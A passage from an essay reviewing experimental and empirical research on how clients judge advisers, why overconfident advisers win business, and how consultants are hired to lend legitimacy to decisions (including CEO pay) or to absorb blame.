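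The 43% is ten people at most, and more than half of the students who had seen only correct predictions did not buy the next one. Buying may also have been less foolish than it looks. Suppose a student initially thought there was a 1% chance that the experimenters were using a trick to make every prediction correct. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely with such a trick as without it, so the student should now put the chance at about 14%. The fifth prediction is then worth at least 10 tokens to anyone who plans to bet more than about 70. But when the researchers asked the Singaporean students why they had bought, those who had seen only correct predictions mainly mentioned the predictions' past accuracy, not a trick.

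Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, later repeated the game with 750 students and showed some of them in advance how the researchers had allocated the predictions. Among students who didn't get this explanation, 22% bought after two correct predictions, 27% after three and 36% after four, compared with 12% after three and 16% after four among those who did. Only about 11 students in each version saw four correct predictions, so the last comparison is shaky, but explaining where the streak came from seems to have put buyers off.

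Clients seldom get that explanation, and luck can also produce streaks outside experiments. If 1,600 forecasters toss a coin each year to predict whether the stock market will rise, about 100 will be right four years in a row. Each can truthfully advertise a perfect record, and a client who hears only from those 100 will not know about the other 1,500.

Bregolin and colleagues found the opposite mistake in the ball-guessing experiment from the first section, where participants barely reacted to evidence that should have changed their minds. With seven green balls out of ten, a perfect adviser recommends green 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. The two kinds are equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the adviser is perfect becomes

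- after "green": (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35/0.60 ≈ 0.58
- after "blue": (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15/0.40 ≈ 0.38

After "green", the adviser's next recommendation would be right 79% of the time. That made it worth about 46 points more than always guessing green, and its price was 5 points. So everyone should have bought it after "green" and nobody after "blue". In fact, whichever colour came first, 40% to 49% bought it, depending on the version of the experiment.

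When the researchers asked participants for the chance that the adviser was perfect, the average answer was only 4.8 points higher after "green" than after "blue", when it should have been 21 points higher. In this version, 42% of participants never adjusted their estimate, compared with 52% in a version with six green balls. About one in eight adjusted it in the wrong direction. Participants who rated the adviser more highly were no more likely to buy its advice. Many instead repeated whatever they had done before their last correct guess, even though every round had a new adviser.

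The researchers didn't pay participants for accurate estimates, so some may have entered 50% without much thought. Participants sensibly followed a recommendation more often when it matched the more likely ball colour, but they failed to use the same information to judge the adviser.

The students with the envelopes saw whether each prediction came true. In the ball experiment, participants learned whether the advice was right only after deciding whether to buy more, so they had to judge its quality by how plausible it was. People seem to respond strongly to visible successes, including lucky ones, and weakly to subtler clues, so an adviser's sales depend on something other than quality.

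### Where clients can judge advice

Clients can easily evaluate advice when outcomes are fast, frequent and unambiguous. The same formula works for recommendations that turn out right or wrong, with T as the number of recommendations instead of years. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time and the alternative is a coin toss. The edge is 10 percentage points and the noise in a single recommendation is about 50, so the client needs (2 × 50/10)², or 100 recommendations. That takes just over three months if the adviser makes one a day, and a century if the adviser makes one a year.

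A power company that buys forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand is well placed to judge them. It learns the actual demand within a day, it can agree beforehand how to measure the error, and it can use last week's demand as a free forecast for comparison. It also sees the outcome whether or not it acted on the forecast, so it can judge the advice even if it only partly followed it. But it should not count forecasts for 200 districts as 200 separate tests, because one unexpected cold snap can make them all wrong at once.

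Buyers do punish failures they can see quickly. In Powdthavee and Riyanto's experiment, students who bought a prediction and then lost their bet were significantly less likely to buy another.

A restructure fails on all three counts, since it happens once, takes years to work and leaves managers arguing about what would count as success. Many decisions fall somewhere in between. The retailer in the first section, whose free rule is right for 70% of sites, would need results from about 64 sites to recognise an adviser who is right for 80%. It has 100 sites to consider, but it learns whether the advice was right only for the sites where it opens a shop. Each shop may need a couple of years to show whether it works, and by then the retailer has signed the other leases.

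## Why confident advisers win business

A client who can't tell how accurate an adviser is has to choose on some other basis, such as confidence, which is easy to see. In experiments, confidence helps advisers sell their advice, and competition leads them to express more of it. But people turn sharply against a confident adviser once they see the mistakes, so overconfidence helps advisers only where clients seldom discover their mistakes.

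### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It is a sensible starting point, because someone who knows a subject is usually surer of the answer than someone who is guessing. But the link between confidence and accuracy can be weak, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*.

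The assumption that confident advisers are more accurate becomes unreliable when advisers exploit it. Suppose half the advisers in a market are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. If they all state their true accuracy, a client can find a good one just by asking. If half of the weaker advisers also claim 90%, then a third of those who claim 90% are weak, and advice from the whole group is right only 80% of the time. A client would be wrong to believe the 90% figure, but should still prefer an adviser who claims it to one who admits to 60%. So clients can have good reason to keep rewarding confidence even while many advisers exploit it. If all the weaker advisers claim 90%, clients can no longer use the claim to tell good advisers from weak ones.

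Woo's *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (2025) cites two earlier sources for the idea, a 1995 paper by Thomas and McFadyen and Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), whose experiments made the idea well known. Price and Stone showed college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other leaned the same way on every stock but was about 15 points more confident, saying 80%, for example, where the first said 65%. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, yet the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Two thirds said they would rather hire that one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, the advisers'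 confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

The students may have had a better reason than the heuristic for preferring the overconfident adviser. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, an adviser who says 80% will be closer to the outcome than one who says 65% whenever the stock rises. Anyone who compares the two stock by stock will therefore see the overconfident adviser come closer about two times in three. But the overconfident adviser's misses are larger. If a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0, the average squared error is 0.25 for the adviser who says 80% and 0.23 for the one who says 65%. Few people would do that calculation in their heads, and these students apparently earned nothing for getting it right.

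### How competition raises the claims

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people sell advice to each other. In the first experiment, advisers competed for customers. In the second, each adviser had a single customer, who could accept or decline the advice. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and overconfidence helped them sell in both, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In the third, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

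Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) excerpts a New Scientist report on Moore's research, in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse one adviser's advice.

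An adviser with three rivals has to seem better than all of them, while one with no rivals only has to seem worth the price. If buyers can compare nothing except confidence, the easiest way to seem better is to claim more of it. Competition usually helps buyers because sellers try to outdo each other on what buyers want, but here advisers could outdo each other on confidence, which buyers take as a sign of quality, without improving their advice.

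The escalation also fits other research. Woo describes experiments by Hertz and colleagues (2017) in which two advisers competed to influence a client, and advisers became more overconfident after the client had chosen their rival. Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 theoretical model, which LeCompte summarises, implies that forecasters will rationally state extreme probabilities if their reward depends on their rivals' accuracy as well as their own. The stock example above shows why, because the adviser who says 80% would win a prize for the closest forecast 65% of the time, despite being the worse forecaster on average.

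Competition played a weaker role in a more recent study. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) replicated an earlier finding that people who care more about status overrate their own performance more. The researchers then put some participants in a competitive group and others in a cooperative one. Competition did not directly make people more overconfident, but it did make them want status more. Those who wanted status more were also more overconfident, though that link is only a correlation. Nobody in the study was selling advice, so it doesn't contradict Radzevick and Moore. It suggests that rivalry alone may not be enough to cause overconfidence, and that advisers exaggerate most when confidence wins them customers.

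### The adviser's calculation

Suppose an adviser who is right 60% of the time has a 30% chance of winning a client by admitting it and a 60% chance by claiming to be right 90% of the time. If a sale is worth 100, overclaiming brings in an extra (0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 30 per prospective client on average.

The danger is that the advice turns out wrong and the client checks it against the claim, which costs the adviser future business worth D. For that to happen, the adviser has to make the sale (60%), be wrong (40%) and have a client who checks (probability q). The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 × q × D, so overclaiming pays while

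30 > 0.24qD

If D is 500, or five sales, clients have to check more than 25% of the time for honesty to be more profitable. If D is less than 125, overclaiming pays even if every client checks. D could easily be that low for an adviser who rarely sees the same client twice and whose clients don't talk to each other.

These numbers are invented, and the threshold changes with the assumptions. The formula includes no loss for an honest adviser who is wrong, since they never promised more than 60%. If clients instead drop anyone whose advice fails, the honest adviser also loses 0.3 × 0.4 × q × 500 = 60q, and clients have to check 50% of the time instead of 25%. Rivals who exaggerate can also raise the threshold. If they cut the honest adviser's chance of a sale to 10% and the overclaimer's to 50%, overclaiming gains 40 and loses 100q, which raises the threshold from 25% to 40% even if honest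 advisers lose nothing by being wrong.

Checking deters weak advisers from exaggerating first, because they are wrong more often. An adviser who is right 80% of the time and gains the same extra sales by claiming 90% would lose only 60q, and would stop only if clients checked more than half the time. If clients check 35% of the time, the weaker adviser admits to being right 60% of the time, while the stronger one still exaggerates by claiming 90%. Confidence is then a useful sign of quality again, so clients benefit from checking even if they don't catch every exaggeration.

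*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes an experiment in which people made reports to evaluators and wanted to seem well informed. Many told the truth even when another answer would have been better for their reputation. The evaluators struggled to work out how the reporters were behaving and reacted too strongly to whether a report came true. Clients who react this way would punish honest advisers for bad luck, which moves the threshold towards 50%.

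### What happens when the mistakes come out

In the formula, a confident adviser also loses more than a modest one when both are wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found this with witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. As the British Psychological Society recounts, college students read about a car accident and at first believed the confident witness more than the hesitant one. They then learned that both witnesses had made a mistake unrelated to the accident, about what they had been doing earlier that day, and found the hesitant witness more credible. If clients react similarly, one confident error on a minor point can reduce their trust in everything else an adviser says.

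In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses. The researchers concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about whether it is justified, and then rely on that evidence.

Sah and colleagues tested this in an experiment with real prizes. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate weights from photographs of heads and shoulders, and gave each participant a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They rated the confident adviser who was always wrong lowest, at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the unsure adviser who was always wrong. Confidence helped accurate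 advisers slightly, raising their rating from 3.7 to 4.0.

In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants learned for free whether the adviser had been right, some could pay to find out, and some never found out. The table shows how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting the advice completely.

| Could participants see whether the adviser was right? | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
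|---|---|---|
| Yes, for free | 72% | 63% |
| Yes, at a price | 77% | 54% |
| No | 93% | 60% |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be chance, and the other two are not. With free feedback, accuracy decided how much people followed the advice, whatever the adviser's confidence. Without it, confidence decided, and accurate and inaccurate advisers were equally persuasive. (The measure counts movement in either direction, so it may overstate how far people followed advice.)

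When feedback had a price, participants bought it 32% of the time for unsure advisers and 13% of the time for confident ones, who needed checking most. So q in the calculation above is not fixed, because a bold claim also lowers the chance that anybody will test it. If q is 13%, D would have to be almost 1,000, or ten sales, for honesty to be more profitable.

Participants had some reason not to check. Feedback on a photograph cost one lottery ticket, when the most they could win on that photograph was two, and it arrived too late to improve their answer. A client deciding whether to review a million-dollar project has more to gain relative to the cost of the review. But the review would also cost far more than the feedback did, and for the reasons in the previous section it might not show whether the advice was good.

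The experiment also made exaggeration unusually easy to spot, since an adviser who is 95% confident and wrong five times in a row is clearly overconfident. The adviser in the calculation, who claims 90% and is right 60% of the time, has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five right. In that case, a client who checked all five results would see no sign of overconfidence. Sah and colleagues suggest that Price and Stone's students may have failed to punish the overconfident adviser for a similar reason, as an extra 15 points was too little to notice.

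In the weight-guessing market, by contrast, buyers were willing to forgive a confident adviser's poor record, according to a New Scientist report reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. The difference may be because keeping track of four advisers' results over eight rounds is harder than watching one adviser fail repeatedly.

### Admitting uncertainty without sounding unsure

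Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people don't dislike uncertainty itself, which suggests that an honest adviser need not always be at a disadvantage. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who began by saying they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often picked the one whose advice expressed uncertainty. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception: people disliked an otherwise confident adviser who added "probably".

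A much larger follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), tested whether people act on such advice. It included 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results for small cash rewards. Everyone saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 points in total for a football game, and some also saw a range around it, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, although several of the differences could be due to chance. The increase in the sports studies was only about three percentage points, which is too small to make ranges a selling point, but the results are good evidence that ranges don't put people off.

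People seem to judge advisers more harshly for doubting themselves than for saying the world is uncertain. Lohre (2020) found that leaders seemed less competent when they said they were unsure than when they said the situation was uncertain. An investment adviser who says "nobody can predict this within five points" may sound more expert than one who says "I could be wrong", even if both mean the same thing.

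Whether confidence wins business may depend on the client and the subject. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is fairly certain. In five experiments by Woo, however, people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty involved.

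The honest adviser is still at a disadvantage against a more confident rival. Sports fans know that games are unpredictable, so a flat prediction of the winner may strike them as naive, while a 57% chance sounds carefully worked out. But when one adviser says 60% and another says 90%, the client is comparing two numbers, and the higher one is more appealing. The honest adviser can avoid sounding timid by giving a number, but can't match the rival's claim without lying.

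### Where overconfidence pays

Overconfidence should help an adviser win work most when rivals pitch side by side, results are slow or ambiguous, and the adviser has little repeat business to lose. A large restructuring often meets all three conditions. Most of the Belgian companies had stopped using the large strategy firms a year after their spending on them jumped, so a firm that exaggerates to win a project may be risking little future work from that client. Its reputation with other clients is worth much more, but they usually know even less than that client about how the project went.

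Investment consultants get more repeat business than firms that sell a single project, so they have more to lose by exaggerating. The three UK firms exaggerated their records anyway, and their clients had almost no way to check. By contrast, a company that sells daily forecasts of electricity demand gains little from claiming to be 95% sure when it isn't, because the customer can count the misses within a few weeks.

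Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers with a few dollars at stake. Organisations that buy expensive advice can ask for references and interview the advisers, so they may be harder to fool. But they may want reassurance rather than accuracy. Five studies by Gordon and Schweitzer, described in The Evidence-Based Investor, found that people often ask for advice to feel better about a choice they already prefer. An adviser who says 90% reassures them more than one who says 60%, whether or not the figure is right, and a reassured client has little reason to check it later.

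## Hiring an adviser to make a decision look legitimate

Some decision-makers have already made up their minds when they hire an adviser, and they need to convince other people, such as a board, a workforce or voters. An adviser's name can do that even if the report contains nothing new. The name is most useful to a decision-maker whose plan other people could block.

### How a report quiets opponents

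Suppose a chief executive wants to close a division and five senior managers object. The chief executive hires a famous consulting firm with no stake in the division, and two months later the firm recommends closure. Objecting is now riskier and less likely to work, because a manager who disagrees with the chief executive also has to explain why a team of clever outsiders is wrong, and may look like someone protecting their own job.

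An adviser's report can stop opposition even if it makes objecting only slightly harder. Suppose one of five managers would object alone, a second would object if one colleague already had, a third if two had, and so on. Without the report, all five object. If the report makes the first manager unwilling to go first, nobody objects, although the other four feel as they did before. The managers could still resist by agreeing in advance to object together.

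The economist Robin Hanson thinks making decisions look legitimate is much of what management consultants are for. His argument, quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson's theory of young consultants* (2012), tries to explain why companies pay huge sums for advice from recent graduates who have studied the industry for a few months. He argues that plenty of people inside a company already know what is wrong and how to fix it, but senior insiders block the change because they would lose status. The chief executive can't overcome them alone, but can with the backing of a prestigious outsider. This would also explain why consultancies recruit from elite universities. Their graduates are the cheapest people with the most prestigious affiliations, are bright enough to judge the arguments, and have few old loyalties that opponents could call bias.

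Consultants can't fire anybody or hold up a project, so it is odd that insiders give way to them. In *Status As Strength*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that people inherited a habit of using features such as intelligence and charisma to guess which side will win. The guess is then self-fulfilling, because few people want to oppose the side they expect to win. The evolutionary claim is speculative, but the five managers would give way even if it were false.

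Hanson offered no data, and some readers who had worked as consultants disagreed in replies on his blog, Overcoming Bias. One with ten years in the business said that chief executives get their advice from partners with 15 or more years' experience, while the graduates do the supporting work. Another doubted that a degree from a famous university intimidates anyone, because determined opponents can wait until the consultants leave and then obstruct the plan.

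### Why outside approval counts

Decades earlier, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan made a broader version of this argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many practices because society regards them as proper, whether or not they make the work more efficient. A university keeps certain departments because a university is supposed to have them, even if few students enrol. Organisations gain support and money by observing these ceremonial practices, which they often keep well apart from their daily work. Commissioning a report before a restructure can be one of these practices. It can show that the managers went about the decision properly even if nobody reads the full report.

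Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to avoid inspecting such practices closely, since an inspection might show that the practices achieve nothing. This is one possible reason so many consulting projects have no formal performance measures. Another is that their results are hard to measure.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations become alike partly because those unsure of what works copy others that seem successful, and because a few large consulting firms spread the same models to many clients. In one example, a public television station reorganised itself into divisions on the advice of a major consulting firm. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and it duplicated some services. But they expected it to convince corporate sponsors and partners that the station was becoming more businesslike. If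 it convinced them, the advice may have been worth buying even though it made the station less efficient.

The historian Christopher McKenna argued in *The World's Newest Profession* (2006) that American consultants came to sell legitimacy as well as expertise. Avakian and Clark (2012), citing his book in *Management Consulting*, report that there was one consultant for every 100 managers in 1965 and one for every 13 in 1995. Legitimacy could help explain why the growth lasted so long, because a client that has learned a technique doesn't need to buy it again, while every new controversial decision needs a new endorsement. But new techniques, including computers, also kept arriving, and companies were outsourcing many other services at the time.

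### What investors make of it

If hiring consultants impresses outsiders, a company's shares should rise when it announces the hire. Donald Bergh and Patrick Gibbons tested this in 2011 by measuring excess returns, the part of a share's price change that the wider market doesn't explain. *Why Do Firms Hire Management Consultants?* (Klein, 2011) reports that the excess returns were positive and statistically significant, and that they were larger for companies that had been doing well.

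Investors reacted before the consultants had finished their work, so they can't have been responding to the quality of the report. They may have taken the hiring as a sign of competent management, as the legitimacy theory predicts, or they may have expected the advice to be good.

One result counts against Hanson's theory. The effect didn't seem to depend on the consulting firm's reputation, and if clients were paying for prestige, hiring a famous firm should have moved the share price more. But his theory is about opponents inside the company, and share prices don't show whether they gave way. The sample is also unusual, because companies rarely announce that they have hired consultants and, as Bijnens and colleagues note, are selective when they do. A struggling company may well keep the hire quiet. Klein adds that interpreting the result would require data on companies that could have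 hired a consultant but didn't.

### Consultants who justify the boss's pay

Executive pay is a better place to look for advisers hired to make a decision look legitimate, because the decision is public, the amount is in dollars, and the executive being paid often has influence over the board that decides. About 90% of large U.S. public companies use pay consultants, who choose a peer group of companies, supply data on what those companies pay, and recommend a package. Since late 2006, companies have had to disclose who these consultants are.

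*Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels* (Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker, 2012) cites a 1997 study by Wade and colleagues, which found that companies with larger salaries and bonuses for the chief executive were more likely to refer to consultants when justifying pay to shareholders. It also describes a 2008 draft by Kevin Murphy and Tatiana Sandino, who studied 938 U.S. companies and found that pay was higher at those that used consultants, and higher still at those that got their comparison data from more than one. Murphy and Sandino concluded that companies were using the extra consultants to legitimise excessive pay.

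Murphy and Sandino also found that pay tended to be higher when consultants worked only for the board's pay committee than when they worked for management, CBS News reported. The reason may be that a consultant who looks independent makes a large package easier to defend. If consultants simply pleased whoever hired them, this result would be surprising.

*Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (Murphy and Sandino, 2020) found that the link between consultants and higher pay held after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The link came largely from the more complicated pay plans that consultants design. But causation also ran the other way, since companies with highly paid chief executives were more likely to hire a consultant. Shareholders' advisory votes on pay suggested that they valued consultants' advice only when the consultants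 sold the company nothing else. So shareholders seem to care whether an adviser appears independent.

A rule change let researchers test what companies wanted from their pay consultants. From early 2010, a company had to disclose what it paid its pay consultant for pay advice and for other services if the other services came to more than $120,000. Many large consultancies spun off their pay practices, so clients had to choose between a specialist and their old multi-service firm. Chu, Faasse and Rau (2018) used that choice in *Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?* to separate companies that probably wanted help setting pay well from those that probably wanted help raising it.

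Cambridge Judge Business School's *Compensation consultants lead to higher CEO pay* (2014) gives figures from an earlier version of their study, which covered more than 1,000 U.S. companies from 2006 to 2012:

- Companies that hired pay consultants for the first time raised the chief executive's pay by 7.5% compared with other companies.
- After the new rule, companies that switched to specialists paid about 10% more than those that stayed with a multi-service firm.
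- Pay rose by 13% at companies whose managers took on an additional specialist of their own.

The rule was meant to protect shareholders from consultants with conflicts of interest. If these figures are right, some companies responded by hiring consultants who looked more independent and then paying their chief executives more. But companies chose whether to switch, and those already planning a big raise may have been the most eager to do so. In the published version, Chu and colleagues conclude only that some multi-service consultants are not conflicted and some specialists do not protect shareholders.

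Armstrong and colleagues found a similar problem in data on 2,110 companies. Those with weak governance, meaning poor oversight of the chief executive, paid their chief executives more and were more likely to use consultants. Among companies in similar economic circumstances, those with consultants paid more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also matched the companies on governance. This is strong evidence against the idea that consultants raise pay at every company that hires them. It is compatible with weak boards using consultants to justify pay they would have approved anyway.

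A consultant can make high pay look normal by choosing whom to compare it with. *Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay Peer Groups* (Leung, 2024) covers 1,075 U.S. companies, which compared their chief executive's pay with that of about 19 peers on average. A potential peer was 49.3% more likely to be chosen if it used the same consultant. An innocent reason for this is that the consultant already has that company's data. But companies also tend to choose peers with highly paid chief executives, and this tendency was stronger among peers that shared the consultant. The more such peers a company had, the less likely it was to drop its consultant.

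The best evidence on the other side is *Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025), which followed 989 large and medium-sized U.S. companies from 2007 to 2014. Boards were more likely to replace their consultant after paying the chief executive unusually well for the company's size, industry and performance, the opposite of what we would expect if consultants kept their jobs by inflating pay. After the change, pay fell by $213,700 for chief executives who had been overpaid. In more than 20,000 director elections, shareholders gave directors more votes after the board changed consultants.

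Some boards want accurate advice on pay, but they put little pressure on consultants to give it. About 21% of companies changed consultants each year, and a large rise in excess pay (one standard deviation) increased that chance by only about one percentage point. The fall in pay was less than 3% of the average chief executive's $7.6 million. The pattern was weaker at companies with powerful chief executives, where shareholders need it most.

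### Cover, or a way past obstruction

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that leaders often hire consultants to rubber-stamp controversial decisions they already wanted to make. They add that organisations that outsource important work stop learning how to do it. Michigan Public's *Need a consultant?* notes that Mazzucato and Collington lack hard data for their claim that consultants earn far more than the value they provide. Anecdotes about rubber-stamping are easy to find. One commenter on Marginal Revolution said they had seen prestigious firms change key parts of a report to suit the executive who hired them, but refuse to change much less important parts. Those refusals would help the firms look independent with little risk of upsetting the client.

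But paying an adviser to endorse a decision already made can be worth the money. Suppose closing the division in the earlier example would save the company $10 million. The finance department has said so for years, but the five managers have always blocked the closure. If a $1 million report gets the closure through, the company is $9 million better off, even though the consultants told it what it already knew.

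If the closure would have gone ahead anyway, the company has wasted $1 million, unless the report made the process less bitter. If the managers were right and closing the division loses $10 million, the report has cost the company $11 million, because it removed the people who would have stopped the closure. For plans with these stakes that can't get through without a consultant's endorsement, hiring consultants makes the company money overall if more than 55% of the plans are good. The company therefore depends on the chief executive's judgement and on the consultants' willingness to reject bad plans.

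Hanson's argument assumes that the chief executive is usually right and the opponents are protecting their status. Opponents may also know things the chief executive doesn't. Hanson concedes in *Status As Strength* that buying status for one side may bring gains only at the other side's expense. If both sides hire consultants, the client pays twice and the balance of power may not change. Both sides do sometimes hire their own consultants on pay, as the board and the managers did in about 6% of the annual observations in Chacon and colleagues' data.

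Executive pay is also an unusually hard case in which to defend hiring an adviser for legitimacy, because the chief executive gains personally from the decision. The evidence on pay therefore probably exaggerates how wasteful the practice is when a company closes a factory or merges two departments. There is almost no direct evidence either way on those decisions, since the Belgian companies' gains may have come from new knowledge rather than legitimacy.

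To tell cover from unblocking, researchers would need to know what the decision-maker intended before hiring consultants, and whether opponents could have stopped it. A company could lodge its plan with an auditor before the consultants arrive. If the report matches the plan and nobody had the power to block it, the company bought cover. If opponents had already blocked the plan, researchers could compare its results with those of similar blocked plans at companies that didn't hire consultants. They would need drafts and abandoned plans as well as final reports, because consultants sometimes tell a chief executive "you're wrong", but usually not on paper, according to a reader's comment on *Status As Strength*. Researchers could also give boards identical reports, with a famous firm's name on half of them. This would measure how much the name persuades people, but not whether it persuades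 them of the right things.

### Why prestige wins

A decision-maker who wants legitimacy should hire the adviser whose approval the audience trusts most. Suppose a chief executive proposes a plan that the board thinks has a 50% chance of being good, and the board will pass it only if that chance reaches 75%. The board believes that a famous firm endorses every good plan and 20% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the firm's endorsement raises the chance to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, and the plan passes. If the board believes that an unknown firm endorses every good plan and half of bad ones, that firm's endorsement raises the chance to only 67%, and the plan fails. The unknown firm may actually be stricter, but that doesn't help the chief executive unless the board knows it.

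The famous firm can even lose business by being accurate. If half of all plans are good and the firm really endorses only 20% of bad ones, a chief executive has a 60% chance of getting an endorsement. If the firm secretly endorses 60% of bad plans, the chance rises to 80%. The board passes every endorsed plan in both cases, but the share of passed plans that are bad rises from 17% to 38%. A chief executive who cares mainly about getting the plan through will prefer the lenient firm.

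Once the board believes that the firm endorses more than a third of bad plans, an endorsement no longer makes the board 75% confident that a plan is good, so it is useless to the chief executive. A prestigious firm therefore has good reason to refuse plans that are likely to fail in public. It has much less reason to refuse a mediocre restructuring, because the board may never find out whether it worked.

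## Hiring an adviser as protection from blame

Legitimacy helps a decision-maker get a plan approved, while protection from blame matters later, if the plan fails. A manager who wants that protection can be better off hiring an adviser who makes failure more likely.

### When worse advice is the safer choice

Suppose a manager has to choose a new payroll system. If the manager decides alone, the system fails 20% of the time, and the manager's penalty for a failure is 100 in lost bonuses, promotion and reputation. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the manager follows an adviser, the system fails 30% of the time. But the manager can then say that the experts recommended it, and bears only 40% of the penalty, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 40 = 12. The manager therefore hires the adviser, even though the company pays a fee and faces a higher risk of failure.

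More generally, let f₀ be the failure rate when the manager decides alone, f₁ the failure rate with the adviser, and s the share of the penalty that the manager still bears. Leaving aside the fee and any legitimacy, the manager hires when

s × f₁ < f₀, or f₁ < f₀/s

With s at 40%, the manager would accept an adviser who failed up to 50% of the time.

In the decision-maker's sum from the first section, A is −10 because the worse advice raises the expected penalty from 20 to 30. B is 18 because the adviser absorbs 60% of that 30. The manager gains 8 before subtracting F, and so hires the adviser as long as F is less than 8. Worse advice makes B larger because there is more blame to share.

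When two advisers offer the same protection from blame, the manager prefers the more accurate one, but a less accurate adviser who offers more protection may be hired instead. If full blame for a failure counts as 100, the manager's expected blame is 13.5 with an unknown adviser who fails 15% of the time and leaves the manager with 90% of the blame. It is 12 with an adviser who fails 30% of the time but leaves the manager with 40% of the blame, so the manager hires the second adviser.

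Advisers can also take some of the credit for a success. Suppose a success is worth 50 to a manager who decided alone and 40 to one who followed an adviser. The manager now does better alone, by 20 to 16. If a success is worth only 20 alone and 16 with an adviser, the manager does better hiring one. Protection from blame should therefore matter most in jobs where people notice failures much more than successes, and a pension trustee's job is probably one of them. Hiring an adviser can also attract blame, as it did at the Australian National University.

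### How blame moves in the laboratory

The calculation works only if people blame a decision-maker less when somebody else was involved in the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. In groups of four, one student, the chooser, decided how to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. A fair split gave everyone five points, while an unfair split gave nine each to the chooser and a second student, the delegate, and one each to the two receivers. In some versions, the chooser could pass the decision to the delegate, who then had to make it.

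In some versions, one receiver, picked at random, could also punish the other players by giving up one point to take away up to seven of theirs. Both receivers had to say beforehand how many points they would take in each possible situation. The table shows the average number they took after an unfair split.

| Who decided if the chooser passed on the decision | Taken from a chooser who split unfairly | Taken from a chooser who passed on the decision | Taken from the delegate after that | Share of the punishment the chooser still bore |
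|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 31% |
| A die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 64% |
| The delegate, over ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 | 25% |

Passing the decision to the delegate cut the chooser's punishment by more than two thirds. The receivers moved most of the punishment to the delegate. They were no more forgiving overall, since they took slightly more from the two players combined than when the chooser split unfairly (5.27 points against 5.02). If a manager could shift that much blame to an adviser, s would be 31%, and the manager would accept an adviser who failed more than three times as often.

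Choosers seem to have expected this. When nobody could punish them, 6 of 35 (17%) delegated the decision, compared with 20 of 36 (56%) when receivers could. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. Because 40% of delegates split unfairly, it earned the chooser 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly.

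Blame moved less easily to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Fewer choosers used the die, at 39%, though that difference could be chance. (Where an AI adviser would fall between a person and a die is a separate question.)

In another version, the chooser could either split fairly or pass the decision to the delegate, which was the only way to get the unfair split. Receivers therefore had good reason to suspect choosers who passed it on, but they still took only 1.53 points from the chooser and 2.85 from the delegate.

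Over ten rounds with changing groups, the receivers also did not learn to punish choosers more harshly for delegating the decision. The choosers, however, delegated more often over time, from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

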